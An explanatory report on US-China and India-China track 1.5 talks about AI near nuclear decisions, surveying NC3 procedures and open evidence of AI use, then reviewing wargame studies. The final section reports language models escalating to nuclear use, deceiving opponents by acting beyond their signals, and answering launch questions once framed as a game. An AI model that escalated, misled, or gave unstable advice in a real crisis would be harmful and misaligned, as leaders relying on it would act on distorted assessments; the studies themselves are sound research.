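# Track 1.5 talks on norms for AI near nuclear decisions: the case for US-China and India-China dialogue

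## What is a track 1.5 dialogue, and where does AI come near a nuclear decision?

A Track 1.5 dialogue is a meeting in which serving officials, attending in a private capacity, talk with outside experts and with their counterparts from another country. It falls between official diplomacy and academic exchange, and governments tend to use it for subjects that are too sensitive or too new for formal negotiation. The use of AI in systems that support nuclear decisions is both, and no treaty limits it. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but much of the more detailed discussion has taken place in meetings where participants cannot commit their governments.

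### The three tracks

Diplomats sort dialogues into numbered tracks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials meet in their official capacity, and what they sign or announce can commit their states. Track 1.5 mixes non-governmental experts with officials who speak only for themselves. Track 2 has no serving officials, only people such as scholars, retired officers and former diplomats. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses roughly these definitions and adds that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries the weight of government-to-government talks.

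That holds whatever title the participants give their document. Despite its treaty-like title, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) is a set of recommendations that former officials and outside experts agreed on at four days of Track II talks in Beijing on the digital economy.

Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues are hard to tell apart. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, found no hard-and-fast rule for doing so. One series of US-China nuclear talks was first called Track 2, with a few officials present, but Wheeler thought Track 1.5 was the better name once more officials came. Pacific Forum (2024), a policy institute in Hawaii, also notes that people often disagree over the definitions. Chinese participants have told their American counterparts that they hold coordination sessions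 before the meetings, and a scholar who arrives with a coordinated position is probably closer to an official than the label suggests.

The term "Track 1.5" is currently used for talks on AI, and not only on its military uses. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August meeting in Beijing between Chinese agencies and think tanks and US participants, including the Asia Society, with AI and trade on the agenda.

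### Why governments bother

Governments find these talks attractive partly because they can disown the result. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official R. David Edelman said that Track II talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He was speaking of the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years. Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who, according to USIP, use the meetings to go beyond their talking points and get reactions to "trial balloon" ideas before those ideas enter the formal policy process. The channel can stay open even when official talks break down. But a government that can disown the talks can also ignore a good proposal that comes out of them.

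Edelman also argued that officials don't have time to sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders who do. This argument is weaker for AI because the outsiders have mostly not been technical people. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few scientists or industry representatives.

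Practitioners use the word "transfer" for moving ideas from a dialogue into government. An official who attends a Track 1.5 dialogue can take an idea straight back to the office. Participants in a Track 2 have to brief someone, send a memo or publish, though USIP suggests that the absence of officials can make the conversation franker. A speaker quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) was fairly confident that AI would not have been among the deliverables of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit without Track 2 dialogues, but it is hard to check what would have happened without them. Americans who took part in the older security talks told Wheeler that a major shortcoming was the failure to turn even modest ideas into government action. Both accounts could be right, because getting a topic onto a summit agenda requires much less from a bureaucracy than adopting a specific measure does.

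### From sensor to launch order

US doctrine separates the authority to use nuclear weapons from the systems that support it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the wider system of people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communication links through which the president does so. For example, the president's choice of a strike is part of NC2, while the satellite whose data prompted that choice is part of NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. A promise about who decides to use nuclear weapons therefore doesn't cover many of these systems.

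That machinery must always carry out a presidential order and must never allow a launch without one. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls these conflicting demands "always/never".

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, reconstructs the American procedure from documents and from interviews with former officials. It runs as follows.

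1. **Sensing.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines shortly after launch.
2. **Warning assessment.** Teams at NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace warning command, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, judge how likely it is that the attack is real.
3. **Conference.** An emergency call draws in more and more senior people until, if the threat holds up, it reaches the president.
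4. **Options.** The president hears a briefing on strikes prepared in advance and listed in a "black book". STRATCOM can build a new option during a crisis, but in a hurry only a small one.
5. **Decision.** Once a strike is under discussion, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference. The president alone decides, and may choose to wait.
6. **Authentication.** A code on a card, the "biscuit", proves that the speaker is the president. It does not launch anything.
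7. **Transmission.** The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a coded message of about 150 characters. Launch crews compare its codes with the ones in their safes before they act.

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, put minutes to these steps for the most hurried case, an incoming Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
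| 1 | Satellites detect the missile's plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
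| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and authenticates |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate it and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

In this sequence the president hears the options before the radars confirm the attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a stricter arrangement, in which the US system raises an alert only after two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat. The Department of Defense text fits Blair's version better, because it describes pairing radar and infrared data as a way to make an assessment more credible, not as a condition for calling the president. Knight-Boyle likewise thinks a president under this pressure might order a launch before the ground radars report.

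Blair's timeline is one expert's reconstruction of one scenario, but other estimates are similar. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority gives a missile flight time of around 30 minutes from Russia and perhaps half that from submarines near the US coast. It also cites some analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

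All of this describes launch on warning, which means retaliating before the attacking warheads arrive. The president does not have to retaliate that fast, because missiles on submarines could survive the attack. Analysts disagree about how dangerous launch on warning is. Critics point to Cold War false alarms. Defenders reply that no president would read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

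A nuclear decision could also grow out of a conventional war, or a president could consider using nuclear weapons first. Retired Lieutenant General Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might then have days or weeks to decide. They could consult allies, ask for new strike plans and read a lot of intelligence. In a slow crisis, AI-written analysis can reach the leader in more ways, and staff have more time to check it. In a launch-on-warning decision, the machine output that matters is mostly the warning itself, and there is almost no time to question it.

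The Chinese and Indian systems differ from the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe China's as simpler, with less Cold War hardware. India has a two-tier Nuclear Command Authority, in which an Executive Council supports a Political Council led by the prime minister.

### Three distances

AI can stand at three distances from a nuclear decision. It can make the decision, inform it, or act on the systems around it.

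**Making the decision** means that software authorises or executes a launch without a person's approval. The Biden-Xi statement addresses this case, which is also the one most people picture. Shanahan considers it well understood and relatively easy to prohibit.

**Informing the decision** covers anything that shapes what the leader and advisers believe. Some of this work is already automated, though not necessarily with AI. Saltini and colleagues list US software that characterises threats from raw sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces and presents options to commanders. AI could extend this work by fusing sensor feeds faster, sorting warheads from decoys and recommending courses of action. They also list tools that compose the launch message once a human has decided. These tools fit this category poorly because a fault in one would corrupt an order rather than an assessment. Although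 their work is clerical, they belong closer to making the decision.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early-warning systems might give leaders more time, or might report an attack that isn't happening. Her example of a false alarm is from September 1983, when a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert false and did not report an attack, because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new. Sunlight on clouds had caused the alert. An officer would find it harder to judge a warning from a neural network, because nobody can easily trace how it reached its output and real nuclear crises have left little data to train it on. Even if a human still makes the decision, automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without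 enough checking, makes them more likely to base it on a false alarm.

**Acting around the decision** covers conventional forces, cyber operations and dual-capable platforms, meaning aircraft, ships or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Most US NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, an overlap specialists call entanglement. If an AI cyber tool disabled a military communications satellite during a conventional war, and that satellite also carried nuclear orders, the state that lost it could not be sure whether the attack was conventional or the start of a nuclear one. The Congressional Research Service reports that US defence officials have said an attack on NC3 assets would be highly escalatory. Shanahan warns that AI able to find submarines or mobile launchers reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and so raise the temptation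 to strike first. A government could use AI in either of these ways and still keep every promise about its own launch procedure.

Whether AI comes near a nuclear decision depends on the job it does, whoever owns the computer. A language model in an ordinary intelligence office is not part of NC3, but if its summary ends up in the president's briefing, it informs the decision. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know this has happened, and wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He expects AI to enter these neighbouring systems almost regardless of what states decide about launch authority. If he is right, a rule on launch authority, which is the easiest to write, covers the place where AI is least likely to be used.

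### Treaties, norms and confidence-building measures

States that want rules on AI near nuclear decisions have three kinds of instrument. One is a treaty, which creates legal obligations for the states that join it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, governs which countries may legally possess nuclear weapons. It binds the United States and China but not India, which never joined.

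A behavioural norm is a shared expectation about conduct that has no legal force. The Biden-Xi statement on human control is one, or at least the start of one. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a system can complete it. A government that broke the norm would therefore break no law, but other governments would be suspicious of it and might do the same.

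A confidence-building measure makes a rival's behaviour easier to read. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, gave each leader a quick way to ask the other what was going on, without changing either arsenal. The two governments signed a memorandum to create it, but the hotline helps them communicate, whereas a treaty like the NPT restricts what its parties may do. A similar measure for AI might be an agreed channel for reporting that a military system has malfunctioned.

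Shanahan thinks formal agreements that bar AI from launching nuclear weapons are unlikely in the near term, and wants all three tracks to discuss the subject in the meantime. Participants in Track 1.5 and Track 2 cannot adopt any of these instruments for their governments, but they can draft the wording of a norm or the procedure for a hotline. A leader can then adopt either without first opening treaty negotiations.

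## How far is AI used in US, Chinese and Indian nuclear forces?

Outsiders do not know exactly how any nuclear-armed state uses AI in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) stated that no specific use by any country was public. There is more evidence about the weapons, factories and sensors around the launch decision. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in February 2026, found AI, or reasons to expect it, in dozens of systems across the three countries, none of which makes a launch decision.

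### What the survey counts

Saalman used only open sources. Some are official, such as white papers, doctrine, testimony and press releases. The rest are technical journals, news reports, think-tank studies and company material, many of them in Chinese. From these she picked the systems "with the strongest potential for AI integration" and noted what AI might be doing in each. A system can therefore be listed because AI would be useful in it, and she acknowledges that details of AI's role are often unavailable.

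The paper sometimes blurs this distinction. Its executive summary lists the DF-26, a dual-capable Chinese missile, among the systems that already have AI-related precision guidance, but the chapter on China says only that AI pattern recognition would help the missile hit moving ships.

The table gives the best public evidence of AI in nuclear command, nuclear delivery systems, and conventional systems that could threaten nuclear forces.

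| | Nuclear command | Nuclear delivery systems | Conventional systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Official plans for warning, planning and decision support | Official and trade reports on bomber maintenance | Official reports of AI-piloted drones; Chinese analysts' fears about tracking of launchers |
| China | Press reports of research on radar data; the link to nuclear warning is inference | Mostly inference from what missiles and bombers would need | Press reports of satellites that recognise ships |
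| India | Nothing specific | An official's remark on missile production; trade reports on fighter jets | Press and company reports of underwater drones |

### United States

Below the president, STRATCOM and other commands nominate and vet targets. Air Force Global Strike Command looks after the Air Force's share of NC3, mostly terminals, radios and their supporting equipment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists NC3 operations and missile threat assessment among STRATCOM's missions. STRATCOM commanders' remarks are therefore the best official evidence on AI in American nuclear command.

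General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making. He also said STRATCOM needed data scientists and spoke of opportunities to close the gap in adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of this had yet to happen.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, gave more detail at a defence intelligence conference in August 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, and that the military must combine space-based sensors with other intelligence to detect threats better. He also described decision-support and wargaming tools that model missions quickly. He said that AI would not replace humans in key decisions, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology.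 All these tools would inform a decision, but Correll was talking about deterrence and warfighting in general, so the speech doesn't establish that any of them feeds the nuclear warning system today.

Some possible uses are closer to the launch order. Saalman reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sees potential for AI in the terminals that connect bomber crews to the command network and in the conferencing system for the president and senior leaders. She does not report that either system already uses AI.

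In US delivery systems, AI seems to do mostly support work. Drones have scanned the surface of B-52H bombers to speed up maintenance, and Saalman finds signs that AI also helps with mission planning. Because the B-2 bomber has similar needs, she infers that it has similar tools. She finds no explicit mention of AI being used on the Trident II submarine-launched missile, and notes that the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

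The US government has published much more about AI in warhead work, which is far removed from any launch decision. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, has published a strategy for using AI in design, manufacturing and inspection. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models.

On the conventional side, Air Force researchers have let AI agents fly an experimental combat drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, in formation with the nuclear-capable F-15E. Here AI acts around the nuclear decision. Saalman infers that such drones might one day take part in nuclear missions.

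### China

China's official papers describe principles more than procedures. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control mentions early warning, command and control and "rapid response" without explaining who does what. Most of the detail comes from a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. According to that report, the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs, holds authority over nuclear use. Its orders would probably go straight to the nuclear launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

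Joint theatre command posts collect and analyse warning data from radars and satellites. AI that a theatre command acquired for conventional war could therefore influence a nuclear warning.

In 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work on deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. The technology would inform nuclear decisions if the early-warning network used it, but nobody has documented such use. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight. Saalman lists this work under guidance for China's own gliders, but it looks more useful for tracking other countries' gliders.

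She also describes several military contracts from 2020, including one for an AI platform that detects cyber threats. Many of these examples come from a 2021 study by researchers at Georgetown University. A contract is evidence of what a unit ordered, but little evidence of what it uses six years later.

There is even less evidence on delivery systems. Saalman thinks the H-6N and H-20 bombers may have some AI decision aids, and notes that Chinese discussions of AI do not cover the country's submarine-launched missiles.

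Satellite surveillance is a better-documented use of AI around nuclear decisions. Press reports in 2022 described a commercial satellite, Jilin-1, that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and another satellite that used AI to track the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. Submarines are much harder to find than carriers, but Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites a recent *Foreign Affairs* article reporting that Beijing has placed sensors in the oceans and in space with the aim of eventually tracking US submarines around the world. If Beijing succeeded, it would threaten the US ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability.

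### India

India described its command arrangements in a short statement in 2003 and has released little official information since. Only the Political Council can authorise nuclear use, and the Executive Council, chaired by the National Security Advisor, carries out its directives. The statement also provides for a commander-in-chief to manage the Strategic Forces Command and for alternative chains of command for retaliatory strikes.

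Saalman reports no specific AI use in this structure, but two news reports from early 2026 link the Strategic Forces Command to AI. Its commander, Lieutenant General Rana, told NDTV (2026) that AI is "not futuristic" and that the military has to absorb it now. At a February summit, the command also showed a home-built AI tool for monitoring India's borders, according to IANS's *India signals shift to AI-driven warfare after India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The tool would inform decisions about incursions, and would affect a nuclear decision only if a border clash escalated far beyond that.

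The head of an Indian state missile laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory uses AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Saalman also writes that India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a processor from the French company Thales that analyses images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. However, one of the trade reports she cites describes an upgrade from November 2024. Deliveries to India ended in 2022, so India's jets may not have this processor.

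Indian shipyards and defence laboratories are developing underwater drones for surveillance and possibly for strikes. Saalman worries that one could collide with a Chinese or Pakistani vessel in the Indian Ocean and set off an escalation.

### Unequal openness

Saalman ranks the United States first for official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second and India last. A 2022 report from India's Department of Defence Production covers military AI from logistics to autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian officials whom Saalman interviewed in 2018 refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

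Indian statements in 2026 have come a little closer to addressing AI in nuclear decisions. In February, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri raised responsible military AI, a national framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, and India's nuclear doctrine in the same speech in Geneva (News On AIR, 2026). In *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) reads the speech as support for human judgement in nuclear decisions. That reading may be generous, since News On AIR presents AI and nuclear doctrine as separate points. The same month, Business Standard (2026) quoted Lieutenant General Vipun Singhal, who named strategic stability among the things that AI puts under strain. In June, according to NDTV, an Indian ambassador called for human judgement "throughout the AI lifecycle", but was speaking about military AI in general.

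The American lead in openness also has limits. In a commentary for RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) call both the United States and China opaque about AI in NC3, which is compatible with Saalman's ranking. The US government publishes its command structure, its principles and much of its laboratory research, but not which models process warning data. It also skipped the nuclear posture review that many expected in 2025, so its last full policy statement dates from 2022.

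The three countries are not equally open, so it is hard to tell from this survey which uses the most AI. China's list is long in large part because American researchers search Chinese procurement records. India's short list could mean that it uses little AI in its nuclear forces or that it discloses little about that use.

### Speed, false alarms and resilience

The officers who want AI in nuclear command give mostly practical reasons. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describes a 2025 panel at which Air Force and Space Force officers discussed using AI to shorten decision cycles and get orders through quickly and securely. They also saw uses in intelligence processing, maintenance and logistics. Rivalry is another reason. Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly could gain an "existential advantage", and Yuan observes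 that the major nuclear powers pursue AI in NC3 because they assume the others are doing so.

Lin thinks that AI could help to resolve conflicting warning signals faster, but that it could make a false alarm worse when all the signals agree on something false. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm, and someone had to look beyond the sensor data to catch the mistake. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce.

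The RSIS commentary warns that a system might also mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack because it has so little real data to learn from. Shanahan fears that using AI throughout the command system would give leaders false confidence in what they see.

AI might improve resilience by helping orders get through, but it also gives an attacker new things to corrupt. Chinese analysts whom Yuan cites expect opponents to disguise their missile launchers or contaminate the data that trains recognition software. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Correll told the same August conference that controlling information may come to matter as much as controlling terrain. If he is right, a system that summarises information for leaders is an obvious target.

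### The Chinese debate

Some Chinese experts think that AI could make nuclear rivalry safer. Saalman summarises a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who argue that states which distrust each other have to guess at each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. AI could also help to verify disarmament. If it made one side's missiles easier to destroy, that side could strengthen its silos. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University added that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

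The same authors also see dangers. Chen and Zhu point out that AI can be destabilising without destroying a country's retaliatory force, simply by making retaliation less credible. Like Shanahan, they expect the tracking of mobile launchers to increase the pressure to strike first, and they report that China and Russia already worry about American work on it. The threatened side could attack or deceive the other's sensors, but this would make accidents and misjudgements more likely. Yuan cites Zhang and others, who worry that neither side could predict what the other's AI would do in a crisis. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, fears that leaders would doubt an opaque system's output in an emergency. This is the opposite of automation bias, but would be just as unhelpful when leaders have only minutes to decide.

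American analysts have a similar fear. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose US missile submarines. It suggested exploring mobile land-based missiles as a supplement, but Chen and Zhu expect AI to find mobile launchers.

The Chinese writing draws heavily on Western work and much of it is academic, so it is a poor guide to what the military is building. Yuan found little public information about how far China's nuclear forces use AI. In Yuan's reading, Chinese analysts put fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and want humans to stay central. They are also reasonably confident that stability will hold, because AI's nuclear uses are still limited and nuclear-armed states harden, hide and duplicate their retaliatory forces.

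### Functions or doctrines?

Saalman argues that AI functions are a better basis for talks than doctrines. The three countries publish very different amounts of doctrine, and the wording changes. A year after Xi and Biden agreed on human control over nuclear use, China returned to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapon systems" in its white paper. Technical, media and industry reports, however, exist for all three countries. Indian and Chinese experts who could not discuss who may authorise a launch might still be able to discuss how often image-recognition software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher.

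This seems right, but the survey is only a first step towards a comparison because it uses different headings for each country's systems. Autonomy is the only function that appears in all three sets of headings. Officials could also decline to confirm any of the reports.

Lin argues that the risk of an AI function depends on the nuclear posture around it. The same warning software is more dangerous in a country that might launch on warning than in one that would wait. Experts could start by discussing AI functions, but they would eventually have to discuss doctrine too.

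Lin also suggests that a function carries less risk when the stakes are low, companies already pursue similar uses, and people have time to review the output and clear criteria for judging it. It should also be possible to isolate the system if it fails and limit the damage. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions. Combining warning data during a missile attack is riskier, if only because people would have little time to review the output.

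## How do AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Outsiders can test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not the software that handles nuclear warning data. A leader's staff could use such a model to summarise intelligence or draft options. In simulations since 2024, researchers have had language models run imaginary countries and advise real ones, and have counted how often the models choose nuclear weapons. The rate ranges from almost never to every time, sometimes for the same model.

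### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. In each game, models led two nuclear-armed states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

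On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked actions from a 30-step ladder, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Accidents sometimes pushed a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

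| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (by accident) |
| Actions that matched its public signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London, where Payne works, describes the same figure as the share of games with nuclear threats. The paper's figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it includes every action at or above the step for a limited strike, and two of the higher steps are only threats. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a smaller but still extreme action that an accident escalated to full-scale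 war.

Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes. No model used any of the ladder's eight steps for concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Against the other models, it won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of its deadline games. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The deadline games also had different storylines, some about national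 survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The models also deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had signalled. This is weak evidence that a model would mislead the leader it serves, because the game's rules allowed players to bluff their opponents.

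The forecasting errors are probably more worrying if a model is used as an adviser. In two deadline games, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its signals, and GPT-5.2 attacked right afterward. In one of these games, Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide a real strike but still predicted only a threat, so a leader who read only the forecast would have missed the warning.

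### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring rules favoured escalation. The side that acted at the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a concession usually lost ground. The scenario texts given to the models also encouraged escalation. According to one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that never concedes under these rules may only be trying to win the game.

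The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules don't explain everything. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played an alliance crisis for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and finished in 16 turns. In the "total annihilation" scenario, Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. Claude opened another by returning its forces to their starting positions, on the grounds that its intelligence about the coming attack was only "moderate with significant gaps".

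Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to give firm statistics for every finding. Payne also expected newer versions to replace these models soon, and they have.

### The 2024 studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is one of two earlier studies that shaped this research. In it, five language models each controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Some runs escalated suddenly and unpredictably.

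Nuclear use was rare among the models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose it, and it made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose it about 7 per cent of the time, and once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models might have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which focuses more on how crises get worse than on how they end. They did not test this, and they called their work a proof of concept.

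*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with human experts in a simulated US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the game, which had no nuclear options, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Payne's paper describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but *Human vs. Machine* says only that they "can be more aggressive". In the first half of the game, for example, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets.

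Members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did.

### Replications and newer models

Later work does not show that newer models are reliably more restrained. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 more recent models in 2025 and found results similar to Rivera's. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that Xu's team ran 14,400 simulations and that stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic behaviour.

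A partial replication of Rivera's game, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), had more encouraging results. It used one small model with little safety training, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. With an added instruction to write down ways to de-escalate before acting, the model's average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their result could also mean that a few words favouring escalation might make a model more aggressive.

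In the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, acting as advisers, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They collected some 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

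The advice also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. India's rate was also among the lowest. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, were the most escalatory, but another Chinese model, ERNIE, was the least, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its advice.

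Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found far higher launch rates in a much starker test. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt described the state's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians. Even when the state was already winning and had no need to strike, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in every English-language run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

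Language made a large difference for some models. In that same situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent did not test Chinese or Hindi, so the results do not show whether staffs in Washington, Beijing and New Delhi would get different advice from the same model.

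Payne, Jensen and Touchent all tested GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare their set-ups.

| GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a state against a nuclear-armed rival, no deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Lead a state against a nuclear-armed rival, with a deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in 100% of games |
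| Advise a state whose opponent cannot retaliate (English) | 100% of runs |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, a single figure for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons would mean very little.

### From player to adviser

No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The experiments also have no real stakes, and framing a question as a game can bring out answers that a model would otherwise withhold. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question became a move in a board game.

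Two results weaken the objection that nothing is at stake in a simulation. The human experts in the Taiwan Strait game also had nothing at stake, yet the models differed from them on many actions. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that they were in a simulation, and the models still escalated.

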